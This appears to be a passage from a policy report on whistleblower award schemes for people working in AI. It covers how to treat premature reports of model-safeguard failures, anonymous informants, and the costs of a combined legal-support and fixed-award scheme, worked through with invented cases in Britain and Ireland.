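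An AI scheme should treat false reports differently from premature ones. Fisher's proposed offence covers people who know that their report is false, and an AI scheme should go no further. If a tester defeats a model's safeguards in three of ten attempts, the observed failure rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%. The tester should be free to report the problem after ten attempts, but the regulator should run more tests before paying a reward.

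An AI scheme would also have to decide how to treat anonymous informants. HMRC refuses to pay them, whereas Beri and Baker want AI staff to be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The lawyer could wait until a payment is due before confirming the person's identity to the office. Beri and Baker also want the office to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report, to offer witness protection to those threatened with violence, and, in the United States, to arrange visas for whistleblowers from abroad.

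### A combined scheme for the invented case

A sensible scheme would cover legal costs and lost income for any worker who reported on reasonable grounds, and add a fixed award once experts confirmed the finding. It would reserve percentage-based awards for fraud and other cases that end in a large penalty.

If the fixed award were £300,000, the London researcher would receive it after the regulator repeated the tests. The scheme would also pay up to £100,000 for lawyers and £108,000 in replaced income, for a total of up to £508,000. The award would not depend on whether the company went ahead with the release. To recover the equity, the researcher would still need a successful tribunal claim or a payment from the compensation fund. The Dublin engineer would need an Irish or EU scheme with similar terms.

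The evaluator would receive the fixed award only if the testing firm or the developer ignored or hid the result, but could get legal and income support either way. If the developer then cancelled the testing firm's contract in retaliation, the firm could apply to the compensation fund, a remedy that PIDA does not give it.

The scheme would pay out about £8.1 million a year if it made 20 fixed awards and ten people each needed the full legal and income support. Staff and any compensation for lost equity would cost extra. The £8.1 million is about 0.09% of the turnover of a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. The numbers of awards and claimants are guesses, but even ten times as many would cost such a company less than 1% of its turnover.

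Beri and Baker advise governments to introduce whistleblower programmes gradually, since a very generous scheme could give AI companies a reason to resist outside audits. Britain could begin by covering legal costs and replacing lost income, which need no expert judgement about AI. Fixed awards would have to wait until ministers gave the AI Security Institute, or another body with the same skills, the power to receive reports and repeat the tests.
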